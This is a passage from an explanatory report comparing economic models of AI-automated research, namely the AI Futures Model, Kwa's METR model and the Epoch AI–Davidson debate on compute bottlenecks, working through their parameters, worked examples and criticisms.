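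How much this helps depends on how far plenty of work on one task can cover for a shortage on another. With ρ at −2, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only a third. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labor on a share f of the tasks. Human coders spread themselves over what remains, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as many people as before, and total coding labor becomes

L = (1 − f)^(−1.5)

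Automating half of the tasks multiplies coding labor by 2.8, automating 90% multiplies it by 32, and automating 99% multiplies it by 1,000. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the multipliers would be 2, 10 and 100. All these figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which is one reason partly capable AI speeds up research so little in this model.

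Critics have questioned the model's fixed list of tasks. AI can write most of a company's code while contributing a much smaller share of the value, because much of that code has little value and no person would have bothered to write it. The model leaves out work that becomes worth doing only because AI makes it easy. One of the modelers agreed that the task-based formula, though standard in economics, may not describe coding with AI agents well. He would have preferred a detailed account of how people delegate work to agents and review it, but the team did not develop one in time.

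### From coding labor to experiment throughput

The model then applies the parallelization penalty by raising total coding labor to the power λ = 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders have the same effect as the original coders working ten times as fast. It raises experiment compute to the power ζ = 0.65, so ten times as many chips increase the adjusted compute input about 4.5 times. The CES function combines the two adjusted inputs into experiment throughput, X. Its ρ of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, just below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, so the inputs are mild complements.

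Take a company with both inputs equal to 1 and suppose that experiment compute has a weight of 0.7, a value chosen for illustration. If the number of coders rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, λ reduces the increase to tenfold, and

X = [0.7 + 0.3 × 10^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155) = 0.910^(−6.45) = 1.84

A hundred times as many coders make the company 84% faster. As coding labor grows without limit, the second term inside the brackets approaches zero and throughput approaches 0.7^(−6.45), or about 10. With a compute weight of 0.5 instead of 0.7, throughput approaches about 88.

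| Coding labor | After λ = 0.5 | X with compute weight 0.7 | X with compute weight 0.5 | X if Cobb-Douglas, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.38 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.84 | 2.86 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.92 | 6.69 | 3.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4.12 | 13.1 | 7.94 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 10 | 88 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the weight because the elasticity is so close to 1, which means the formula raises the weight to a power below −6. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the ceiling almost ninefold. With ρ at −1, the same two weights would give ceilings of 1.4 and 2.

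The ceiling is also far off. With the weight at 0.7, a company would need almost 30 million times as much coding labor to get halfway to it. As in the earlier CES example, the result stays close to Cobb-Douglas for smaller increases, here up to about a hundredfold. In that range, adding coders yields disappointing returns mainly because of λ and labor's low weight.

In this example, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by 37%, about as much as multiplying the number of coders by ten. Cutting compute to a tenth reduces throughput to about a third. Multiplying both inputs by ten raises throughput only fourfold, because of the two exponents.

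The weight of 0.7 agrees reasonably well with the modelers' other estimates for the present. They estimate that AI currently multiplies coding labor by 1.8, which becomes 1.34 after applying λ and gives a throughput multiplier of 1.09. That is close to Lifland's median estimate of 1.1 for the current speedup of software research as a whole, while a weight of 0.5 would give 1.16. This checks only internal consistency, since the same people supplied both estimates.

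The same equations show why this model gives partly capable AI a smaller effect than the April 2025 model did. If AI supplies unlimited labor on the tasks it can do, it must be able to do about a third of coding tasks to be worth 1.8 times as many coders. If that share then follows an S-shaped curve up to 100% at the Automated Coder level, it is 79% at the halfway point, measured in the logarithm of effective compute. That gives at most ten times the coding labor, which becomes 3.2 times after applying λ, and a throughput of about 1.4. Even with its bug fixed, the April model had an uplift of 1.87 halfway to its own milestone, which was somewhat more demanding.

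### Judgments about hypothetical laboratories

Nobody has observed a company with unlimited coders, so the modelers set the throughput parameters by asking what would happen to imaginary ones. One imaginary company loses nine tenths of its experiment compute and keeps everything else. Another has unlimited coding labor but no additional chips. An estimate of how fast research would go in each case, relative to today, gives an equation for the unknown parameters:

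speed with a tenth of the compute = [γ·(0.1^ζ)^ρ + (1−γ)]^(1/ρ)

speed with unlimited coders = γ^(1/ρ)

These two equations have three unknowns, so neither answer determines the weight by itself, and the modelers need at least one more judgment. For example, the cut in compute would reduce a company's throughput by two thirds if γ is 0.7 and ζ is 0.65, or if γ is 0.5 and ζ is 0.87. But unlimited coders would multiply throughput by 10 in the first case and by 88 in the second.

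The modelers' 90% interval for how much unlimited coders would multiply the pace of research runs from 2.0 to 201. At the low end, automating every coding task could at most double the pace, while at the high end, scarce compute would hardly matter for a long time. If ρ stays at −0.155, the interval corresponds to compute weights from 0.90 down to 0.44. The example's weight of 0.7 and a weight of 0.5 are both well inside that range, so the interval gives little reason to prefer either.

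The question about unlimited labor can also be misread. A respondent may picture a very large number, such as a thousand times today's coders, and answer that research would go ten times as fast. That answer would set the model's ceiling at 10, and a thousandfold increase in coders would then give a speedup of only 2.4. For a thousandfold increase to give a tenfold speedup with the same λ and ρ, the compute weight would have to be 0.28 and the ceiling about 4,000. Asking about a specific number of coders would avoid this ambiguity and would probably be easier to answer.

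The surveys behind the wider set of parameters are small. Twelve people answered the modelers' questions about research taste. In an earlier survey, from late 2024, four researchers at frontier AI companies estimated that AI was making their companies' research 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. AI Futures describes only some of the parameter values as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered how abundant AI cognitive labor would affect research. They thought overall progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. Their scenario includes better choice and design of experiments, so it should give a larger speedup than unlimited coding alone. The upper part of the modelers' interval therefore looks high, though the bottom fits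 the interviews well enough. Both sources offer guesses rather than measurements, and neither provides direct evidence on whether labor can replace scarce compute.

### Fixed shares of compute

The model divides a company's compute among training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages. One critic asked why the modelers did not assume that the company would divide its compute optimally. The best division changes as AI improves. In the example with a weight of 0.7, doubling experiment compute raises throughput by 37% at the start, by 41% once coding labor has grown a hundredfold, and by 57% in the limit of unlimited labor. A company with abundant AI coders would therefore have reason to move chips from running coders to running experiments.

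The modelers replied that they expected this to change the results less than other things they were working on. They were also unsure what "optimal" should mean. For example, a company that wanted to maximize its effective compute at the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments at first and then switch it all to training, but the modeler who raised this example found such deadlines unnatural. Optimal shares could also make the equations harder to solve.

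He suggested a simple test. If the company were dividing its compute well, moving one chip from automated coding to experiments would not change the growth of software efficiency. He guessed that the model would fail this test, which would mean that its fixed shares waste some compute and make progress in the model slower than necessary. The size of the slowdown depends on how many chips are misallocated. If automated coders use only a few percent of the chips, for instance, moving all of those chips to experiments would not add much.

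Companies have a larger reserve of compute outside research. Another reader pointed out that they run models for millions of customers and asked whether they could give research twice as much compute. In the example, doubling experiment compute has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in coders. A company could do this without any advance in AI, but only once or twice before it ran out of chips to move.

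Lifland thinks that companies with vast amounts of AI labor would also shift to research that needs less experiment compute. The model leaves out this shift, which is one reason he expects somewhat faster progress after full coding automation than in the model's forecast, as AI Futures explains. In the equations, the shift would lower the compute weight and so raise the ceiling.

Critics have similar doubts about using parameters estimated for human staff to describe AI workers. AI researchers might learn to run each experiment with less compute. They might also coordinate better than people do, which would weaken the penalty on parallel work. The modelers agreed that AI and human labor should ideally have different penalties. If λ were 0.8 for AI coders, a hundredfold increase would multiply throughput by 2.5 instead of 1.84, though the ceiling would still be 10. Raising the ceiling would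 require experiments that use less compute.

### Research taste

The model multiplies throughput by research taste outside the CES function, so doubling taste doubles research effort no matter how many chips the company has. The company in the example would need about 210 times as many coders to get the same gain. This is why AI Futures expects taste to drive any rapid acceleration after AI has automated coding, while further improvements in coding matter less and less.

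Researchers interviewed by Forethought said that AI could get far more insight out of limited compute by designing better experiments and choosing better research directions and projects. AI might also remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising experiments early, or run experiments at a smaller scale. It could favor improvements that need no large experiments, such as better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools). Most of these methods avoid waste, though, and a company that has stopped wasting compute can't repeat the gain. The researchers also noted that progress would still have to wait for experiments to finish. AI Futures acknowledges that its model treats compute as the bottleneck and says it wants to think more about limits on serial speed.

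The modelers quantify taste by starting with human researchers. They assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve in which each standard deviation up multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

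AI's taste goes on the same scale. The number of standard deviations by which AI exceeds the median researcher rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. As a result, taste itself rises as a power of effective compute:

T is proportional to (C × S)^m

In the median case m is 0.248, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies AI's research taste by about 1.8. Going from the level of the median researcher to that of the 99.9th percentile takes about a 200-fold increase in effective compute. The modelers have no direct data on AI research taste, so they estimated m from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This is a sensible substitute only if taste behaves like those measures.

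The model assumes that as AI improves, it replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and then averages taste across the whole company. AI taste has little effect at first.

| AI's taste among human researchers | AI's taste | Company average | Gain over humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| far below everyone | close to 0 | 1.09 | none |
| median | 1.00 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 1 standard deviation above the median | 1.53 | 1.59 | 46% |
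| 2 standard deviations above | 2.33 | 2.34 | 114% |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | 238% |

AI that matches the median researcher improves the company's research taste by an eighth, because it improves the taste of only the weaker half of the staff. AI that matches the best researcher raises research effort to 3.4 times what human taste alone would give, because everyone then works with the AI's judgment.

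Taking a simple average of researchers' taste is questionable because the best few researchers at a company set directions that everyone else follows. Their taste probably counts for more than their share of the headcount. Under the model's average, the top 0.3% of researchers, with a taste of about 3.7, supply only about 1% of the company's total taste. The modelers accepted this point from a critic and said they had intended to replace the mean with something better but did not get to it. A more accurate version would have to track each person's and each AI's experiment budget, which they thought would be complicated. They added that the model also leaves out any benefit from combining human and AI taste.

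If the best researchers already guide the whole company, its present taste is closer to 3.7 than to 1.09. An AI as good as the median researcher would then add almost nothing, and one as good as the best researcher would raise the company's taste by much less than a factor of 3.4. The simple average therefore probably overstates how much AI taste helps before AI surpasses the best people. This overstatement matters less afterwards, when every further improvement in AI taste improves the whole company's taste under either assumption.

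The treatment of research taste above the human range is harder to defend. AI Futures defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median, counted in standard deviations. If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, the AI is 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation kept the same effect, the AI's taste would be 3.7 cubed, or about 51. The same critic had no idea whether such a researcher could find ideas fifty times as good as the median researcher's.

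The modelers answered that the full model includes limits on taste, so its growth falls below this exponential at high levels. For the human range, they cited their survey of 12 people. They used the answers to compare the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher was the best of 1,000 people and 0.95 if the best of 100. Both are close to 1, the value a lognormal distribution implies. The modelers advised great caution about this result. It supports the assumed shape among human researchers but provides no evidence about levels that no human has reached.

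### When taste alone speeds up progress

Suppose that AI has replaced all human researchers, and the company then gets no more chips and no further benefit from coding. Software efficiency can still rise through taste. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's taste, which speeds up further work on software. Meanwhile, new improvements become harder to find. With training compute fixed, taste is proportional to S^m, and the Jones equation becomes

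dS/dt = k·S^(1−β)·S^m

Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = k·S^(m−β)

If m is above β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates without any other input. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity. If m is below β, rising difficulty outweighs improving taste and progress slows. The condition does not depend on λ, ζ or the compute weight, so someone could believe that scarce compute severely limits what coders can do and still expect an explosion in software progress if taste improves fast enough.

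In the median case m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so progress slows. The modelers express this as b, the time that one doubling of research uplift takes divided by the time that the previous doubling took. Under these assumptions, uplift and taste rise together. Taste doubles each time S rises by a factor of 2^(1/m), which in the median case means about four doublings of software efficiency. The time needed for each doubling of S changes in proportion to S^(β−m). Putting these together gives

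b = (2^(1/m))^(β−m) = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the median values, b is 1.21, so each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer than the one before. The median is close to the point where doublings would start getting shorter, which would happen if taste improved about 27% faster with effective compute or if β were about a fifth lower.

The parameters are uncertain, and AI Futures finds a taste-only singularity in 38% of its simulations. In 17%, b is below 0.7, the value it attributes to the takeoff model behind AI 2027, where each doubling took 30% less time than the last. Reaching 0.7 requires m to be about twice β. If b stayed at 0.7, the doubling times would add up to only 3.3 times the first, and uplift would grow without limit within that time. In the actual model, limits on taste prevent this. Under the formula, b also cannot fall below 0.5, however quickly taste improves.

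The 38% reflects the modelers' uncertainty about m and β, and is little guide to how often such an acceleration would occur in reality. The figure is partly due to a low β. AI Futures describes its estimate of how readily research turns into software efficiency as fairly aggressive. With β at 0.315, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually raises software efficiency ninefold, compared with twofold when β is 1.

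Progress can be fast even in simulations that fail the condition, because the condition leaves out growth in compute and improvements in coding. Companies keep buying chips after AI has automated research, which raises both experiment compute and training compute, and the added training compute also improves taste. Better coding helps a little. The same value of b therefore corresponds to a faster takeoff in this model than in the AI 2027 model, which held compute constant.

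A reader of the model objected to treating taste as unaffected by the shortage of compute. The reader argued that taste is a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, and that people and AI systems acquire it by running experiments or studying other people's. Taste also loses value as research moves on, because experience with small models or older methods becomes a poorer guide to new ones. Textbooks and expert interviews could give AI a good start, but they would not keep its taste current.

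If this is right, AI's taste depends on experiment throughput as well as effective compute, and throughput depends on chips. A company with a fixed supply of chips could gain new experience only slowly while its old experience lost value. The effective m would be lower than 0.248, and a taste-only singularity would be less likely than the simulations indicate. Learning more from each experiment could offset some of the drop in m. The size of the drop depends on how well taste learned on one generation of models transfers to the next, and on how many experiments AI needs to learn it.

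## A simpler METR model with no ceiling from scarce compute

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and several of them rest on guesses about hypothetical laboratories. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a smaller version that he considers easier to understand and more robust. It keeps the feedback loop between AI and research but has only eight parameters. It combines labor and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function and gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and warns that his opinions on its parameters could change.

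### Current automation in place of the time horizon

To extend the time horizon trend as far as an Automated Coder, the AI Futures modelers must assume how much easier or harder each further doubling gets. Changing that assumption can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to support such a precise assumption.

He starts instead with the share of AI research tasks that AI could do in January 2026 and how quickly that share rises with effective compute. METR's note suggests measuring them by running randomized trials of AI assistance, surveying staff at AI companies about their current uplift, or giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

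One of the AI Futures modelers doubted that uplift data would narrow the forecast, because there is so little evidence about present uplift or its trend, but he accepted that uplift might become the better starting point by the end of 2026. Kwa also can't easily test his model on the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Dropping the time horizon removes one doubtful extrapolation, but his model still has to extrapolate from today's limited automation to almost complete automation.

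### Human labor on the remaining tasks

Kwa's equation for software progress is

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^a · E^z · S^(1−β)

Here L is human research labor, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is compute. The exponents a and z set the diminishing returns to labor and to compute, and their sum corresponds to λ, the exponent on combined effort. The last term comes from Jones.

The term L/(1−f) reflects the same reallocation as in the AI Futures Model, with people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they never hold up the work, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. If AI takes over nine of ten equally important tasks, the tenth gets ten times as many people, and effective labor rises tenfold.

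This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they can speed up only part of it. If the part that takes nine tenths of the running time becomes instantaneous, the rest still takes as long as before, so the whole program runs ten times as fast.

The automated share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

f/(1−f) = (C·S/Q)^v

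Q is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets the speed of automation. The left-hand side is the ratio of automated tasks to human ones. Going from 50% to 90% automation raises this ratio from 1 to 9, which takes about 520 times as much effective compute when v is 0.35. The ratio can grow without limit, but f never reaches 1, so people always do some of the work.

### Educated guesses

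Kwa describes his assumptions as "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labor's share of the exponents, a/(a+z) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| a + z | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor | doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
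| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; annual growth then falls from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The simulations draw the uncertain quantities independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the ends of each range unlikely. Kwa's colleague David Rein would narrow the range for 1/v to between 2.1 and 4.2, which would remove the fastest automation curves.

For an example well within these ranges, set a to 0.25 and z to 0.65. Automating 90% of tasks multiplies labor by ten and research output by

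10^0.25 = 1.8

One year of 2.6-fold compute growth multiplies research output by

2.6^0.65 = 1.9

A year of buying chips therefore adds slightly more to output than automating 90% of research tasks. Doubling the human staff adds only 19%. The gain from automation is also smaller when measured from January 2026, because AI could already do some of the work. Going from 25% automation to 90% multiplies output by about 1.7, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by about 1.5.

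This result comes from labor's low share. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI, which the compute-only forecast used in its appendix, give labor a weight of 0.67. With that weight and the same total exponent of 0.9, automating 90% of tasks would quadruple research output, while a year of compute growth would raise it by only a third.

Some apparent disagreement about labor comes from how modelers measure it. In a July 2026 note, Kwa (2026) cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Greenblatt's labor term is the speed at which researchers work, while the February model's is the equivalent number of researchers. If λ for headcount is 0.5, as in the AI Futures Model, Greenblatt's exponent on headcount is about 0.28 (0.55 × 0.5). That is close to the 0.25 in the example, although his exponent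 on compute is lower than any in Kwa's range.

The assumption about current automation may already be out of date. In the same July note, Kwa used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI has sped up nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function for coding and other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. After considering several other models, he made a central estimate of about 2.5. A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast is worth at least 2.5 researchers, so in the February model AI would be doing at least 60% of research tasks.

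Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with this analysis. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because AI may write longer code for the same function, or researchers may ask it for tools they hardly need. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, a rough central figure from an earlier METR trial, his estimate falls to around 2. That would still put automation at or above the top of the February range.

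### What more automation buys

The comparison below uses the same values of a and z, and the earlier AI Futures Model example, which gives experiment compute a weight of 0.7. In both columns, compute is fixed, AI labor on automated tasks is unlimited and research taste is left out. The automated share covers all research tasks in Kwa's model but only coding in the AI Futures Model.

| Share automated | Research output, Kwa's model | Years of 2.6-fold compute growth with the same effect | Experiment throughput, AI Futures example |
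|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| approaching 100% | no ceiling | no limit | 10 |

The two models use different equations but give similar results until automation is nearly complete. Kwa's model has a stricter limit on labor, because work on one task can't substitute at all for work on another, but a looser limit on compute. In the AI Futures Model, additional coders eventually stop helping if chips are scarce, whereas in Kwa's model every tenfold cut in the share of tasks done by humans multiplies research output by 1.8, however few chips the company has.

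Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that covers both treatments of tasks. If AI labor is unlimited and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the most labor a company can have is

L·(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Kwa's model is the case σ = 0, which gives a tenfold increase at 90% automation. At the same level of automation, the AI Futures Model's σ = 1/3 gives a 32-fold increase, and Tadepalli's own calibration of σ = 0.61 gives about 370-fold. All three values of σ are elasticities of substitution between tasks, not between labor and compute.

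Anthropic's coding figures suggest that σ = 0 is too cautious, at least between coding and other research work. If the two were perfect complements and researchers had split their time equally between them, even instantaneous coding could only double useful code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work. Kwa calculates that with σ at 0.3, an eightfold increase in code output would mean that AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and that researchers now spent only 3.5% of their time on it. He finds this implausible and infers that σ is at least 0.5. This inference is weaker if some of the extra code wasn't worth writing.

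### Why software progress does not explode

METR's note states that the model can't produce faster-than-exponential growth unless its inputs grow that way too. The equations show why sustained acceleration is impossible within the assumed ranges. Once AI does most tasks, 1/(1−f) grows at a rate of v times the growth rate of effective compute. Write n for the growth rate of human labor and assume that experiment and training compute grow at the same rate, g_C. The Jones equation then gives a long-run growth rate of

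g_S = [a·n + (a·v + z)·g_C] / (β − a·v)

Without automation, the two a·v terms disappear. With a at 0.25, z at 0.65 and both β and 1/v in the middle of their ranges, the input growth that Kwa assumes until 2029 would then sustain a 3.4-fold rise in software efficiency each year. Automation raises this to 4.8-fold, close to the fivefold growth he assumes for January 2026. If compute only doubles each year and staff grows 10%, the long-run figure falls to 2.6-fold. In this example, AI assistance mainly helps sustain rapid progress that would otherwise slow down.

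If human labor and compute stop growing, progress speeds up only when a·v is above β. The largest possible a is 0.35 and the largest v is 0.67, so their product is at most about 0.23. The smallest β is 0.3, so no combination of Kwa's values meets the condition.

Kwa's result depends on his assumption that tasks cannot substitute for one another. Tadepalli's version allows substitution, which changes the left-hand side from a·v to a·v/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5, its largest value becomes 0.47. Acceleration is then possible for some of Kwa's other parameter values if the supply of AI workers also grows fast enough.

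### One compute series for every use

The equation above uses E for research compute, but Kwa uses a single compute series throughout. It goes into research output, multiplies S to give effective compute, and determines how many AI workers a company can run. A 2.6-fold increase in compute therefore raises research output 1.9-fold and also raises the best AI's effective compute 2.6-fold, which increases automation.

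*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) separates experiment compute, training compute and the inference compute that runs AI workers. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback from AI to research. The paper also includes data as a possible bottleneck. Kwa's model leaves out data and uses a single compute series. The single series causes no error if a company divides its chips in constant proportions, because each use then grows at the same rate as the total. However, the model can't show what happens when a company moves chips from experiments to AI workers, or when serving customers takes a growing share.

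Kwa's treatment of AI labor also holds only if there is enough inference compute. For human work to be the only bottleneck, the ratio of AI labor to human labor must be at least the ratio of automated tasks to human tasks, which is 9 at 90% automation and 99 at 99%. If there is less AI labor than this, people get more done by taking back some of the automated tasks. In Tadepalli's model, research labor is then the sum of human and AI labor, so automating more tasks doesn't increase it.

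Under Kwa's assumptions, this problem shrinks with time. He assumes that AI labor grows with compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is 13-fold a year at the start, while human labor doubles each year. AI labor per person therefore grows 6.5-fold a year, faster than the required ratio, which grows at most 5.5-fold. The problem grows instead if better software makes AI workers more capable without reducing the compute each one needs. AI labor per person then grows only 1.3-fold a year, while the required ratio grows at least 1.8-fold.

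Tadepalli criticizes another model for treating AI labor as abundant, and the same objection applies to this one. In 80% of his simulations, which hold compute fixed, the efficiency of AI workers is a tighter limit than the range of tasks they can do. Growing compute would loosen that limit, but the limit would still need checking.

### The argument for Cobb-Douglas

The AI Futures modelers' plausible range for ρ, the substitution parameter between labor and compute, includes zero, the Cobb-Douglas value. According to METR's note, Kwa asked Lifland why they hadn't used zero. Lifland replied that a Cobb-Douglas function gives unlimited progress when compute becomes unlimited and labor stays constant, which he finds implausible.

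Kwa guesses that a company with unlimited compute would need days to weeks to build superintelligence, which means research would go 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Afterwards it might develop algorithms in months that people with today's compute would take billions of years to find. With z at 0.65, a Cobb-Douglas function gives the thousandfold speedup at about 41,000 times today's compute.

This reply doesn't fully answer Lifland. A company with unlimited chips could run unlimited AI workers, so its research labor would not stay constant. The example also concerns abundant compute, whereas the dispute over automated research is mostly about abundant labor with scarce compute. Kwa could be right about unlimited chips even if a million AI researchers would soon exhaust the experiments a small cluster can run.

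His other argument suits the forecast better. Over the period he simulates, the ratio of effective labor, L/(1−f), to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, the ratio hardly changes because the two grow at about the same rate. For changes of this size, a Cobb-Douglas function gives nearly the same answer as the AI Futures Model's function, which treats labor and compute as mild complements, as the earlier example showed.

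Even in the faster simulations, where labor grows more than compute, compute contributes more to the growth of research output. If labor rises 100-fold and compute tenfold, a company has a tenth as much compute per worker as before. But with the example's exponents, the added labor multiplies output by 3.2 and the added compute multiplies it by 4.5.

One of the AI Futures modelers replied that the ratio changes much more in their own model because AI eventually does all the coding. He agreed that Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, where automation is never complete. The choice of function therefore depends on whether the model assumes AI can take over the last human tasks.

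Kwa's argument about the ratio also needs σ to be close to 1. If σ were 0.5 in the earlier example, with all else the same, a hundred times as many coders would raise throughput only 1.37-fold, not 1.84-fold. In a later METR note (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of experiments among the things that could stop an acceleration. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they call their own calibration very loose. Their doubts leave room for Kwa's function but are no reason to prefer it.

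### Which simplifications lengthen the forecast

Kwa intended most of his changes to be conservative, so that a short forecast would not depend on optimistic assumptions about AI.

| Kwa's model | AI Futures Model | Effect of Kwa's choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI never automates every task | AI can automate all coding | later |
| Tasks cannot replace one another | Tasks substitute slightly | later |
| No faster-than-exponential growth in capability | The time horizon can grow faster than exponentially | later |
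| No separate research taste | Better taste multiplies research effort | later, mainly after coding is automated |
| Labor and compute are Cobb-Douglas | Labor and compute are mild complements | earlier |
| Automated tasks never hold up research | AI is only somewhat faster at newly automated tasks | earlier |

METR's note identifies only the Cobb-Douglas function as shortening the forecast. Treating AI labor as unlimited on automated tasks must also shorten the forecast, because it raises research output at every level of automation.

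Leaving out taste also changes what the model can forecast. Kwa treats the judgment needed for small research decisions as an extension of the planning needed for coding, and ignores the judgment needed for larger ones. His milestone therefore covers all of AI research, unlike the Automated Coder, which covers only coding. He offers the model to predict when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress will go afterwards, when superhuman taste might matter most.

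Leaving out a ceiling on labor appears to matter less than economists might expect. One reader who added bottlenecks to the model found that they delayed the forecast by perhaps two years, and concluded that the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered more. Kwa's automation curve also sets him apart from recent work by Chad Jones, whose growth equation these models share, and Chris Tonetti. Princeton (2026) summarizes their argument that automation speeds growth by giving more tasks to rapidly improving machines, but can also create bottlenecks and leave less capital for each task. Kwa thinks the main disagreement is whether AI research is much easier to automate than work in the rest of the economy. His curve implies that it is, but he has no direct measurement of the curve's shape.

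## Can more labor make up for scarce experiment compute?

A company that automates its research will have far more labor per chip than any company has had so far. Scarce chips will then cap its research effort if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute, is below 1, but not if σ is 1 or higher. The AI Futures Model uses a σ of 0.87, and Kwa's Cobb-Douglas function has a σ of exactly 1.

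Whitfill and Wu work out what σ means for a software-only acceleration once AI can fully replace human researchers. Rewritten with β and r, their conditions for an explosion are:

| σ | Progress explodes if |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r is above 1 |
| exactly 1 | r multiplied by labor's weight is above 1 |
| below 1 | β is below 0 |

A β below zero would mean that each improvement makes the next one easier, so even a human staff of constant size would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 nearly rules out an acceleration that continues indefinitely. If σ is close to 1, research could still speed up a great deal before the acceleration ends.

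### Epoch AI's case for a ceiling

Epoch AI thinks labor and experiments are probably complements. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it warned that a model with labor as its only input overstates the case for runaway progress if researchers also need experiments and better software doesn't make those experiments much cheaper. It added that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster hardware lets people explore more complex algorithms.

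Epoch AI made a fuller case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the software fields it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but concedes that these matching rates aren't enough to tell whether experiments complement labor.

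Epoch AI had to borrow a value of σ from another industry. It cites an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval (2014) that σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argues that if AI research were similar, a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had risen tenfold. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.7 means that unlimited labor could make research only five times as fast.

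Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without setting off an explosion. This suggests that research tasks complement one another, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it isn't direct evidence about labor and experiments. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low in quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more, but by default it treats a software-only acceleration as unlikely.

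### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He objects that economists often estimate σ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. Automated research would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over that range. The table shows research effort for three values of σ, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute.

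| Increase in labor | σ = 0.7 (manufacturing) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson also argues that the manufacturing estimates count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. This is a good reason to expect large gains from better AI, but it is weaker evidence about σ. A modeler can put researcher quality outside the CES function, as the AI Futures Model does with research taste, and still believe that extra coders soon run short of chips.

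Economists tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods. Davidson explains this with a hypothesis from Jones that firms can't do much with a sudden influx of workers at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI workers might reorganize research in days or weeks, but a company would still need to find out which new methods work, and some of that would require experiments.

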